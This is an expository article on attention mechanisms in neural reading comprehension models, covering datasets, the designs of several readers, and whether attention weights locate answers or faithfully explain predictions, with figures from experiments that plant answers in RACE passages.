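# Attention in neural reading comprehension: do the weights locate the answer, and do they explain it?

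## The reading comprehension task and what attention computes

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question about a given passage of text. A neural network that does this is called a reader. Since about 2015, most readers have contained attention modules, which give each word of the passage a weight between 0 and 1 and pass on a weighted sum of the words' vectors. Researchers added these modules so that the text containing the answer would count for more than the rest, and they soon began to display the weights as shaded maps to show what the network had read. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights can be interpreted this way. The dispute also applies to today's large language models, because they are built on the Transformer, an architecture that runs many attention modules in parallel.

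### Three formats

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, framed the task as estimating p(a | c, q), the probability of an answer a given a document c and a question q. They made fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, questions from the bullet-point summaries that accompanied articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites, blanking out one named entity at a time. For example, one question about the television host Jeremy Clarkson is "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the answer is the BBC producer Oisin Tymon. The resulting CNN/Daily Mail dataset has about a million questions.

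It also produced questions that can be answered without the article. In "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", a model can guess "cancer" from word statistics alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every entity with an arbitrary marker such as "ent193" and reshuffled the markers each time the network was given an example.

In the span format, the reader answers a question by selecting a stretch of the passage. It gets no list of candidates, so any span could be the answer. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers in the text, collecting 107,785 questions on 536 articles. For example, given the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and a passage about water vapour that "falls under gravity", the reader has to return "gravity".

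The third format is the multiple-choice school exam. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 four-option questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. In one passage, a girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford the postage. The question is why she gave it back. The correct option is that she already knew what the letter said, but the reader learns this only some lines later, when she explains the signs her fiancé had drawn on the envelope. The option that she had no money repeats her own words and is wrong. Crowdworkers classified 59.2% of a set of 500 RACE questions as requiring reasoning over one or more sentences, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD in an earlier study.

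How easily researchers can check where attention falls depends on the task format. In CNN/Daily Mail and SQuAD, the answer appears in the passage at a known position. In RACE, the correct option may not appear in the passage, so the check requires the evidence, which is the passage text needed to answer the question, whether or not it contains the answer words. Evidence is usually much longer than the answer. For *ExpMRC*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) had annotators mark the shortest stretch of text that supports each answer. In the development set of its SQuAD portion, answers average 3 words, evidence 26 and passages 146.

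### From words to weights

A network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and first looks up one vector for each word. "Bank" gets the same vector whether it refers to a riverbank or a bank on a high street. An encoder then adds information from the surrounding words. In the readers of 2015 to 2018, the encoder was usually a recurrent network, which goes through the text word by word and updates a running vector at each step. A bidirectional network also goes through the text from the end and joins the two vectors it holds at each word. The result is one contextual state per word. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which brought attention into translation, describes such a state as holding information about the whole sequence, "with a strong focus on the parts surrounding" the word. The state at "Paris" is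 therefore mostly about Paris but also contains information about the rest of the text.

The question passes through an encoder too and comes out, in the simplest case, as a single vector q. Attention then compares q with each contextual state hᵢ and computes a score eᵢ for the match. A common score is the dot product, hᵢ · q: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. (Bahdanau and colleagues used a small trained network instead.) A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

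αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. The module's output is the weighted sum of the states,

r = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ,

a single vector from which later layers work out the answer.

In a simplified example, the passage is "Mary met John in Paris" and the question is "Where did Mary meet John?". Each state has only two entries, the first large for places and the second large for people. (Real states have hundreds of entries, and few have such a clear meaning.) The question vector is q = (2, −1), which favours places and counts against people.

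| Word | State h | Score h · q | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.015 |
| met | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.041 |
| John | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.015 |
| in | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.111 |
| Paris | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.818 |

The exponentials add up to about 24.5, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. "Paris" scores only two points higher than "in" but gets more than seven times the weight, because each extra point multiplies a word's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. The weighted sum is (1.28, 0.03), close to the state of "Paris". With equal weights of 0.2 it would be (0.4, 0.4), which represents a person as much as a place. The attention mass on a phrase is the sum of its words' weights, which is 0.93 for "in Paris". The phrase's uniform share, the mass it would have if all five words had equal weight, is 0.4.

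The weights sum to 1 whatever the passage contains. Had the passage mentioned no place, the softmax would still have spread the full weight over its words, so a high weight means only that a word matched better than the others. The weighted sum also blends the word vectors. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a UFO that people saw in January and again in March. If both months get the same weight, the sum falls between their vectors, and the nearest word may well be "February". The paper's own reader doesn't compute this sum and instead uses the weights as the probabilities of the answer.

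*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses the same computation under different names. It takes the dot product of one vector, the query, with each of a set of vectors, the keys. The softmax weights then multiply a further set of vectors, the values. The Transformer also divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and each layer runs several of these attention modules, called heads, in parallel.

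### Why people expected attention to find the answer

Before attention, translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one fixed-size vector, and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to fix this, letting the network compute new weights over the source words for every word it produced. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale that runs to 100. Length is a bigger problem in reading comprehension, where the CNN news articles average over 700 words and the answer may be a single word. Hermann and colleagues gave their Attentive Reader an attention module for this reason. *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2019) describes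 the module's purpose as picking out the parts of the passage that are relevant to the question and contain the answer.

Such a network is trained without labels marking the relevant parts of the passage. Training adjusts the attention weights only through their effect on the answer. There is still reason to hope that the weights will favor the relevant text. If the weighted sum is the only route from the passage to the output, a network that gives the useful words little weight should lose accuracy.

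Hermann and colleagues tested a reader whose attention weights were all equal. It answered 39.4% of the CNN test questions correctly, against 63.0% for the Attentive Reader. A crude rule that always chooses the article's most frequent entity not mentioned in the question got 39.3%. The Attentive Reader's accuracy clearly depends on its learned weights, but the comparison doesn't show whether they help by falling on the answer.

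### From focus to explanation

Some researchers also treated the weights as an account of the network's reasoning. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted theirs as a grid of English words against French ones, and the bright cells mostly paired words with their translations, such as "Area" with "zone". They wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a state in generating the next word. Hermann and colleagues shaded the high-weight words in articles to visualise the network's inference, but cautioned that each state also carries information from distant parts of the text.

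Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", but then limited the claim to tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarization. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote the claim as the common view in the field, without that limit.

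Attention weights are used as explanations partly because they are convenient. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, attention supplies one weight per word and is easy to extract, though the weights reflect only one point in a longer computation. Jain and Wallace state the underlying assumption, which is that words with high weights are responsible for the output. An example in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) shows how natural this assumption can seem. When a question-answering model puts its greatest weight on "garden" in "John travelled to the garden", one concludes that "garden" was crucial to the prediction.

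### Localisation, use and faithful explanation

That conclusion conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is localisation, which means that attention falls on the answer or the evidence. Checking it requires the weights and the position of the text. The second is use, which means that the output depends causally on a piece of text. Checking this requires changing the text and running the reader again. The third is that the weights are a faithful explanation, which means a correct account of what produced the output. This is true only if the high-weight words were the ones that mattered and the low-weight words mattered little.

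The fish-oil question is a small case where these come apart. Imagine a reader that gets the question with its entities left in, along with an article on prostate cancer. It puts a weight of 0.8 on "cancer" and answers "cancer", so localisation holds. Now put "infection" in place of "cancer" throughout the article. If the reader still answers "cancer", it is going by the words "fight prostate" in the question and making no use of the word in the article. A shaded map of the original article would look like a good account of how the reader got its answer, and it would be wrong. (Simply deleting "cancer" would be a weaker test, since a reader may use the word when it is there and fall back on a guess when it is not.)

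*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) cites a 2018 finding by Kaushik and Lipton that reading comprehension datasets can contain quirks that let models answer without the passage or without the question. The 2022 study tested a model on its own newly written questions with the passage or the question removed from the input. Accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that these questions did require the missing text.

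Attention can also miss the right word while the output is fine. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared the attention weights of translation networks with word pairings from a standard alignment program. The source word with the highest weight matched the program's choice 77.2% of the time from English to German, but only 14.9% from German to English. In the German-to-English sentence they plot, the weights are off by one position throughout. Translation quality was high in both directions, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch. One possible explanation is that the states are contextual, so a neighbouring word's state can carry the content of the word the network needs. If so, the network uses the right word even though the weights point to the wrong position, and taking the weights literally would be misleading.

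### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of an explanation that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they stress that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

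They illustrate the gap with an invented system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who work with the system make better decisions because they can recognize bad answers from the odd-looking maps, yet the maps don't show how the model decided. In a more worrying example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

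Human approval cannot show that an explanation is faithful, because someone who understood the model's reasoning well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring explanations against human labels, since such labels record what the model should have done, and wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones. A match between attention and the evidence people mark in a passage therefore supports localisation and probably plausibility, but does not settle faithfulness.

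They also object to judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some input, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They want faithfulness graded by degree, for each task and input. A method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. Part of the dispute over attention is about where to set such standards. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply to Jain and Wallace that the verdict depends on how one defines explanation, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still lists the matter as an active research question.

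## What each attention module in the early readers was built to do

The readers of 2015 to 2018 differ in where they compute attention and how they use it. Some use the weights in the middle of the network to mix information about the question into the passage, while others use them at the end to pick the answer. A high weight means something different in each case, so a test of whether attention finds the answer has to start from what the module does. The four modules below are listed in the order they would process a passage, though each reader uses only some of them. In the formulas, hᵢ is the contextual state of passage word i, uⱼ is the state of question word j, and q is one vector for the whole question.

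### The similarity matrix

A single vector q has to hold the whole question at once. In "Where did Mary meet John?", one passage word may matter because it is a place and another because it repeats a name, and one score per passage word cannot keep these reasons apart. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, therefore compare every passage word with every question word. Their reader, BiDAF, computes a table of scores with a row for each passage word and a column for each question word:

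Sᵢⱼ = w · [hᵢ ; uⱼ ; hᵢ ∘ uⱼ]

The semicolons join vectors end to end, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and training sets the vector w.

BiDAF then applies the softmax in two directions. Along row i it gives weights over the question words, and the weighted sum of the question states, ũᵢ, is a summary of the question made for passage word i. For the other direction, BiDAF takes the largest score in each row and applies the softmax to these maxima. That gives one set of weights over the passage, and the weighted sum is a single passage vector h̃. The module's output is a longer vector for every passage word,

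gᵢ = [hᵢ ; ũᵢ ; hᵢ ∘ ũᵢ ; hᵢ ∘ h̃].

Take "Mary met John in Paris" again, with only two of the question's words and with invented scores:

| Passage word | Score with "Where" | Score with "John" | Weight on "Where" | Weight on "John" | Weight over the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| John | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
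| in | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The question summary for "Paris" consists almost entirely of "Where", which is useful information about that word. But the last column, the only one that spreads its weight over the passage, gives "John" 0.67 and the answer 0.25. The module is meant to work this way. Seo and colleagues describe these weights as marking the passage words most similar to some question word, and a passage word that also appears in the question will often be the most similar. The later layers can use such words to find roughly the right part of the passage.

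BiDAF's stated aim is to avoid summarising the passage too early. It passes all the vectors gᵢ through two more recurrent layers before predicting where the answer starts and ends. Since gᵢ contains hᵢ, a passage word with a weight near zero still reaches the output in full. A low weight in this module is therefore poor evidence that the model did not use the word.

Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2016), in *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering*, compute the matrix with plain dot products and normalise it in both directions without taking maxima. Each question word gets its own weights over the passage, and so its own summary of the passage. Each passage word then gets a blend of the question states and these summaries, weighted by how well it matches each question word. In the example, "Paris" matches "Where", so it receives the state for "Where" and a summary of the passage's place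 words. Xiong and colleagues also extend both the passage and the question with a sentinel, a trained vector that belongs to no word, so that the module need not put its weight on any particular word.

The Gated-Attention Reader uses the matrix as a filter. Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*, compute a question summary q̃ᵢ for each passage word, much as BiDAF does, and multiply it into the word's state:

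xᵢ = hᵢ ∘ q̃ᵢ

If a state is (1.5, 0.8) and the question summary is (1, 0.1), the product is (1.5, 0.08), so the first kind of information is kept and the second nearly disappears. A new recurrent encoder reads the filtered vectors, and the reader repeats the procedure with a fresh encoding of the question. Most of the experiments use three such layers, which are meant to pick up different parts of the question.

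### Self-matching

After the similarity matrix, each passage word carries information about the question, but it may lack information from elsewhere in the passage. *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2017) gives the example question "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" The passage says that the AFC champion Denver Broncos defeated the NFC champion Carolina Panthers. Both teams match the word "team" in the question, and the link between "Broncos" and "AFC" distinguishes them. Those two words are close together here, but in a longer passage they could be several sentences apart, and a recurrent network would have to carry the information across every word in between.

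Self-matching makes the connection directly, by computing attention between the passage and itself. Its input is the set of question-aware states, and its scores are

Bᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ) if i ≠ j, and 0 if i = j.

The second case prevents each word from matching itself, since it would otherwise be its own best match. For each passage word j, the softmax turns the scores Bᵢⱼ into weights over the passage. The weighted sum combines information from the rest of the passage, and a trained gate controls how much of it enters word j's state.

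Microsoft Research Asia introduced the self-matching module in its reader R-Net, which reached the best results of its time on the SQuAD and MS-MARCO datasets, according to the survey *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019). R-Net computes the attention weights one word at a time inside a recurrent network. The Mnemonic Reader of Hu and colleagues computes them all at once and stacks three rounds, each with a question-passage matrix followed by self-matching.

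From the second round on, it also adds a term for how much the earlier attention of two words overlapped:

new score = f(vᵢ, hⱼ) + γ (aᵢ · bⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the state of question word i, and hⱼ is the state of passage word j. The vector aᵢ holds the question word's weights over the passage from the round before, and bⱼ holds the passage word's self-matching weights. The parameter γ is learned in training. Two words whose weights fall on the same text get a higher score. In the Super Bowl example, the overlap is about 0.2 for "team" and "Broncos" and about 0.13 for "team" and "Panthers".

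Self-matching produces one set of weights for each word in the passage, and none for the question as a whole. The answer word's set is the most informative, but its weight should fall on the text that supports the answer, such as "AFC", because the module discourages the answer from matching itself. A map of these weights could look quite wrong to someone who expects the highest weight on "Broncos".

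Hu and colleagues set out to fix two faults, one of which is "attention deficiency". They define it as too large a distance between a reader's attention and a "ground truth" attention distribution. But their training procedure never uses such a distribution. It scores the reader only on the start and end of its answer and on the answer's overlap with the correct one.

### Output-layer attention

The module closest to the one in the last section sits just before the answer. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, simplified the Attentive Reader of Hermann and colleagues into what others call the Stanford Attentive Reader. Its inputs are the question vector and the passage states, and it computes

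αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qᵀ W hᵢ),  o = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ.

The score qᵀWhᵢ is bilinear. The matrix W has a trained coefficient for every pair of entries from q and hᵢ, whereas a dot product pairs each entry of q only with the entry at the same position in hᵢ. With W, an entry of q that represents a request for a place can match an entry of hᵢ that represents a city, whatever their positions.

The output o is one vector for the whole passage. The reader compares it with a trained vector for each candidate entity and returns the best match. *MCScript* (2018) describes a version for multiple-choice questions, which uses a second bilinear score to compare o with a vector for each answer option. Lai and colleagues used the same formulation for RACE.

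Chen and colleagues describe the purpose as comparing the question with all the passage states and selecting the relevant information. The prediction depends on the passage only through o, so a state with almost no weight contributes almost nothing. That makes these weights far more consequential than BiDAF's. (A word can still get through by way of its neighbours' states.)

On CNN, the changes raised accuracy from the original reader's 63.0% to 72.7%. Chen and colleagues thought that only the bilinear score mattered and that their other changes just made the model simpler. Its advantage doesn't carry over to every reader: when Seo and colleagues tried different scores in BiDAF, a bilinear one did worse than a plain dot product, at 71.8 against 75.5. (These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap in words between the predicted and the correct answer, out of 100.)

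### Pointing

In the Attention Sum Reader, Kadlec and colleagues removed everything after the attention weights. The reader computes the dot product of q with each passage state, applies the softmax, and treats each weight as the probability that the answer stands at that position. The probability of a word w is then the sum over all the places where it occurs:

P(w) = sum of αᵢ over every position i at which w occurs

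One of their examples is a news story about a crash at a driving attraction, with the question "Officials say the driver, 24-year-old Tavon Watson, lost control of a ____". In the part of the story they print, the answer, "Lamborghini", occurs three times and "Walt Disney World Speedway" occurs once. Suppose the three mentions of the car get weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the speedway gets 0.40, and other words share the remaining 0.15. The car's total is 0.45, so the reader answers "Lamborghini", even though the speedway has the highest single weight. Predicting the reader's answer from its weights requires adding them up for each candidate, so someone who looked only for the brightest word on an attention map would get it wrong here.

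The rule favours words that occur often. Kadlec and colleagues acknowledged this and found that accuracy falls markedly as the correct answer becomes rarer in the article relative to the other candidates. But the bias often helps, because the correct answer is commonly among the most frequent candidates.

Cui, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension*, combine pointing with a similarity matrix. Normalising the matrix over the passage gives a separate set of passage weights for each question word, and these sets have to become one. An earlier reader merged them by a fixed rule such as taking the average. Attention-over-attention also normalises the matrix in the other direction, which gives weights over the question words for each passage word. It averages these over the passage to get one importance βⱼ per question word, and uses the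 importances to combine the passage weights:

sᵢ = β₁αᵢ₁ + β₂αᵢ₂ + … + βₘαᵢₘ

If two question words have importances of 0.7 and 0.3 and give a passage word weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the word's final weight is 0.45, whereas a plain average would be 0.35. The reader then sums these weights over mentions, as the Attention Sum Reader does. The Gated-Attention Reader also does this after its last layer.

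### Aggregating the passage or pointing into it

*Emergent Logical Structure in Vector Representations of Neural Readers* (Wang, Onishi and colleagues, 2016) divides the cloze readers into two classes. Aggregation readers, such as the Attentive Reader and the Stanford reader, build a passage vector and use it to choose an answer. Explicit reference readers choose the candidate with the most attention, without building a passage vector. This requires information about which positions refer to which candidate, which the entity markers in CNN/Daily Mail supply.

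Kadlec and colleagues preferred pointing because blending January with March may produce February. Yet the Stanford reader did somewhat better on CNN than their single model, with 72.7% against 69.5%. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why aggregation works so well there. Let vₐ be the trained vector that the reader compares with o to score candidate a. Because o is a weighted sum, the score is one too:

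vₐ · o = α₁(vₐ · h₁) + … + αₙ(vₐ · hₙ)

Suppose that vₐ · hᵢ equals a positive constant c wherever a occurs and zero everywhere else. The score is then c times the total attention on the mentions of a. In the crash story, the two candidates would score 0.45c and 0.40c, so the aggregation reader would give the same answer as the pointing reader.

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on the Stanford reader. On the CNN development set, vₐ · hᵢ averaged 10.66 at mentions of the candidate and −0.57 elsewhere. The assumption therefore holds approximately, which gives some support to Chen and colleagues' belief that such a reader only needs to learn to return the entity with the most attention.

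The result depends heavily on the markers. Who-did-What is a cloze dataset that leaves people's names in the text and takes the question from a different news article than the passage. The Stanford reader scored 45.8% on it, compared with 58.8% for the Attention Sum Reader. When Wang and colleagues replaced the names with markers and retrained the Stanford reader, it scored 64.5%. They suggest that markers leave the reader with fewer answer vectors to learn, and that a marker with no meaning of its own may be easier to separate from what the passage says about it. So an aggregation reader can learn to use its weights as pointers, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

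### What training rewards

The difference is easiest to see in how training changes the weights. Training a pointing reader minimises −log P(a), where a is the correct answer. Differentiating this with respect to the score eᵢ of each position shows that each mention of the answer gets an upward push of αᵢ(1/P(a) − 1), and every other word gets a downward push equal to its own weight. With the numbers above, the three mentions of "Lamborghini" get upward pushes of about 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12, while the speedway gets a downward push of 0.40. Training therefore moves weight directly from every other word to the mentions of the answer.

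The loss does not depend on which mention gets the weight. Only one of the three mentions is in the sentence about the driver losing control, but the loss would be just as low if all the weight fell on the first, where the car hits a guardrail. Training attention to point to the answer therefore does not ensure that it falls on the evidence.

In an aggregation reader, the push on position i is

−αᵢ (hᵢ − o) · g,

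where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the passage vector, that is, the direction in which changing o would increase the error fastest. A word's score goes up if moving o towards that word's state would make the correct answer more likely. The answer word may well qualify, but so may a neighbour whose state contains the same information. If two states are equally helpful, the training signal has no preference for the one that stands on the answer.

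The similarity matrix and self-matching are even further from the output, and training affects them only through the layers in between. BiDAF and the coattention network learn from labelled positions, since SQuAD gives the start and end of each answer. But those labels apply to the final start and end probabilities, which are a form of pointing, and don't directly constrain the earlier attention matrix.

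| Module | Each set of weights belongs to | It sums to 1 over | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity matrix, one direction | a passage word | question words | a correct final answer |
| Similarity matrix, other direction | a question word (in BiDAF, the whole question) | passage words | a correct final answer |
| Self-matching | a passage word | passage words | a correct final answer |
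| Output-layer attention | the question | passage words | a correct final answer |
| Pointing | the question | passage words | weight on the answer itself |

### Accuracy as evidence

The papers that introduced these modules supported them mainly with ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and measuring the loss in accuracy.

| Paper | Change to the reader | Measure | Full reader | After the change |
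|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Same averaged question vector for every passage word | F1, SQuAD | 77.3 | 67.7 |
| Seo and colleagues | No passage vector h̃ | F1, SQuAD | 77.3 | 73.7 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Question summaries only, no passage summaries | F1, SQuAD | 75.6 | 73.7 |
| Xiong and colleagues | No attention at all | F1, SQuAD | 75.6 | 41.9 |
| Dhingra and colleagues | Same question vector for every passage word | Accuracy, Who-did-What | 68.0 | 65.0 |
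| Dhingra and colleagues | Adding the question summary instead of multiplying | Accuracy, Who-did-What | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| Cui and colleagues | Fixed merging rule (an earlier reader) | Accuracy, CNN | 74.4 | 70.0 |

Some of these gains are large. In BiDAF, the weights over the question words add 9.6 points, while the weights over the passage, the only ones that could fall on the answer, add 3.6.

Seo and colleagues also tried a BiDAF variant whose score omits the product term hᵢ ∘ uⱼ, and F1 fell to 69.7. Without that term, the score is one number for the passage word plus another for the question word. The first number cancels in the softmax along a row, so every passage word gets identical weights over the question. The variant still has an attention module, but the module no longer compares passage words with question words, and the variant performs almost as badly as the version with a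 plain average. This result also suggests that BiDAF benefits from matching each passage word to the right part of the question.

The size of an ablation effect also depends on what replaces the module. On CNN, the Attentive Reader beat its equal-weights version by about 24 points. Hermann and colleagues trained a deeper recurrent network with no attention module, which read the question and then the article as one sequence. It scored 57.0%, within 6 points of the Attentive Reader. Forcing equal weights on a network built around attention therefore lowers accuracy more than leaving attention out of the design. A conventional classifier built by Chen and colleagues, also without attention, beat the Attentive Reader with 67.9%. It used hand-made features, such as how often an entity occurs and whether the words around it match those around the blank.

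Dhingra and colleagues report a similar complication. They gave their reader one extra piece of information about each passage word, namely whether it also occurs in the question. On Who-did-What, the gating module then stopped helping. With little training data the reader did better without it, and with all the data the two versions were equivalent. Part of the module's work on that dataset may simply have been to mark the words that passage and question share. (On CNN it still helped, though significantly so only with the full training data.)

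They also found that accuracy on Who-did-What rose from 57% with one layer to 65.6% with two and 68.0% with three, then levelled off. The one-layer figure comes from earlier published work on the Attention Sum Reader, so other differences may account for some of the first increase. Word vectors pretrained on a much larger corpus, for example, raised accuracy by 5.5 points on their own.

Xiong and colleagues came closest to inferring localisation from accuracy. Their model's F1 score didn't fall noticeably on longer passages, and they took this to suggest that the encoder can focus on small relevant sections and ignore the rest. That is plausible, but they inferred it only from the model's answers. A reader that relied on answer type and word overlap might also score about as well on longer passages.

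### Heat maps as evidence

The papers offered pictures as evidence about the weights themselves. Hermann and colleagues printed heat maps of several CNN articles, for both right and wrong answers. They chose the examples in the main text for their shortness, and say that most articles were much harder. In one example, the question calls a sailor "deceased" where the article says he was "killed", and they take the correct answer as a sign that the reader can connect the two words. They also used the maps to diagnose mistakes. For the question "ent77's X denies claim", the reader chose a wrong entity near the word "claims", and they suggest that it relied on the wrong cue. Another set of maps shows the Impatient Reader, a variant that recomputes its attention after every question word. Its weights are scattered at first and settle on the correct entity only after it has processed most of the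 question.

Kadlec and colleagues printed two attention maps. In the example their reader answered correctly, the attention falls only on named entities. In the example it got wrong, the right answer occurs three times in the article, once together with the word "film", and the wrong candidate it chose occurs seven times, six of them with "film". They think the word probably caused the error. Their reader points to the candidate whose attention weights have the largest sum, so the map fully accounts for the last step, the choice of the wrong candidate. Their explanation of how that candidate got its weights is a guess about the encoder, which the map cannot confirm.

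Wang and colleagues chose a CNN article at random and compared three readers on it: two pointing readers and the Stanford reader, which aggregates. All three put essentially all their attention weight on the entity markers. Training more or less ensures this for the pointing readers but not for the Stanford reader, so the Stanford result is informative, though it comes from a single article. Chen and colleagues, who designed the Stanford reader, had not published any heat maps.

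The pictures for BiDAF show the similarity matrix. In one example "Where" matches locations, and in another the matches are quantities and number symbols. Seo and colleagues note that names in the question usually match the same names in the passage, and they claim only that this helps the model localise possible answers. The repeated names are clues to the answer's position, as "John" was in the example above, so most of the bright cells in such a picture could lie on words that are not the answer.

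The most detailed pictures are of the Gated-Attention Reader. In the main example, the question is a statement that President Obama will push for higher financial regulatory standards at a summit in London, followed by "XXX said thursday", and the answer is Timothy Geithner, then US treasury secretary. For each candidate in the passage, Dhingra and colleagues plotted its weights over the question words after the first and second layers, and then the final attention over the candidates. In the first layer, Geithner's weight is high on the words about financial regulation, and in the second it is high on the mention of the US president. A wrong candidate matches only one of these phrases and gets a lower final score, even though the words around it resemble those around the blank. Dhingra and colleagues conclude that the layers pick up different clues and that the reader combines them.

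Both the picture and the gain from extra layers fit that account. But the first two plots show weights over the question, so they cannot show whether the reader found the right place in the passage. Only the final plot could, and it shows the pointing weights, which training pushes onto the answer anyway. The paper prints several more examples with the same pattern, but it doesn't count how often the pattern occurs or test whether changing the highlighted words changes the answer. None of the other papers did either with its maps. To measure how much attention falls on the answer over many passages, researchers needed text in which they had planted the answer themselves.

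## Measuring attention on an answer planted in the passage

Parikh and colleagues planted answers in the test questions of RACE, a dataset of school English exams. They reasoned that a student who can answer some hard questions should do much better on easy versions of them, and wanted to know whether neural readers do too. They trained five readers on ordinary RACE questions and tested them on versions that nearly gave the answer away. In several of these versions, the answer appears word for word at a known place in the passage, so they could also measure how much attention the readers gave it.

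They chose RACE because it left room for improvement. The best models of the time scored about 45% on it and people about 90%, whereas on SQuAD and CNN/Daily Mail the models scored nearly as well as people.

The five readers were the Gated-Attention Reader, the Stanford reader, the coattention network, BiDAF and the Mnemonic Reader. RACE requires a choice among four options, so they needed a new final step. Lai and colleagues had already adapted the Gated-Attention and Stanford readers, and Parikh and colleagues gave the other three the same kind of final step, in which output-layer attention produces a passage vector and the reader picks the option that best matches it. Training therefore adjusts the attention weights only to help choose the right option, and none of the five readers marks where the answer is in the passage.

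### The edits

The main edits change the passage and leave the question and options alone.

| Edit | What the reader gets as its passage |
|---|---|
| P2 | The original passage, then the question and the correct answer |
| P3 | The original passage, then a statement that combines question and answer |
| P5 | Only the sentences that annotators judged necessary for the answer |
| P6 | Only the question and the correct answer |
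| P8 | Only the correct answer |
| P9 | The original passage between two explicit hints |

For example, one question is why Alice handed her letter back to the mailman, and the answer is "she had already known what was written in the letter". Under P2, the passage is the full story, followed by the question and the answer. Under P8, the passage is only the answer. Under P9, the passage begins with "The answer to [question] is at the end of the passage" and ends with "The answer to [question] is [answer]".

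### Accuracy on the easy versions

These are the percentages of correct choices, for readers that had seen only ordinary RACE questions in training:

| Reader | RACE | P2 | P3 | P6 | P8 | P9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention | 44.1 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| Stanford | 43.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 45.1 |
| Coattention | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 46.4 | 51.7 | 42.0 |
| BiDAF | 41.8 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 42.6 |
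| Mnemonic | 42.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 47.2 | 53.9 | 42.1 |

The test set has 4,934 questions, which gives each figure a sampling error of about 0.7 points. Adding the question and its answer to the passage raised accuracy by 2 points for the Stanford reader and by well under 1 point for the others. The explicit hints in P9 did no better.

The P8 column suggests that misplaced attention only partly explains this. When the passage consists of the answer alone, all the attention necessarily falls on the answer, yet four of the readers still chose a wrong option about half the time, and the Stanford reader did so a third of the time. These errors must arise elsewhere, presumably where the reader compares the passage vector with the options. If attention on P2 had gone entirely to the answer, accuracy would probably have been near the P8 level. By that rough estimate, misplaced attention lowered accuracy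 on P2 by about 21 points for the Stanford reader and by 5 to 12 for the others, and later steps account for the rest of the shortfall.

Another edit adds "Answer is" and the correct option to the end of the question, leaving the passage unchanged. No reader gained more than a point from it. A person would copy the hint straight from the question, but the Stanford reader's result is hardly surprising, because its RACE version uses the question only to compute the attention weights and has no direct path from the question to the options.

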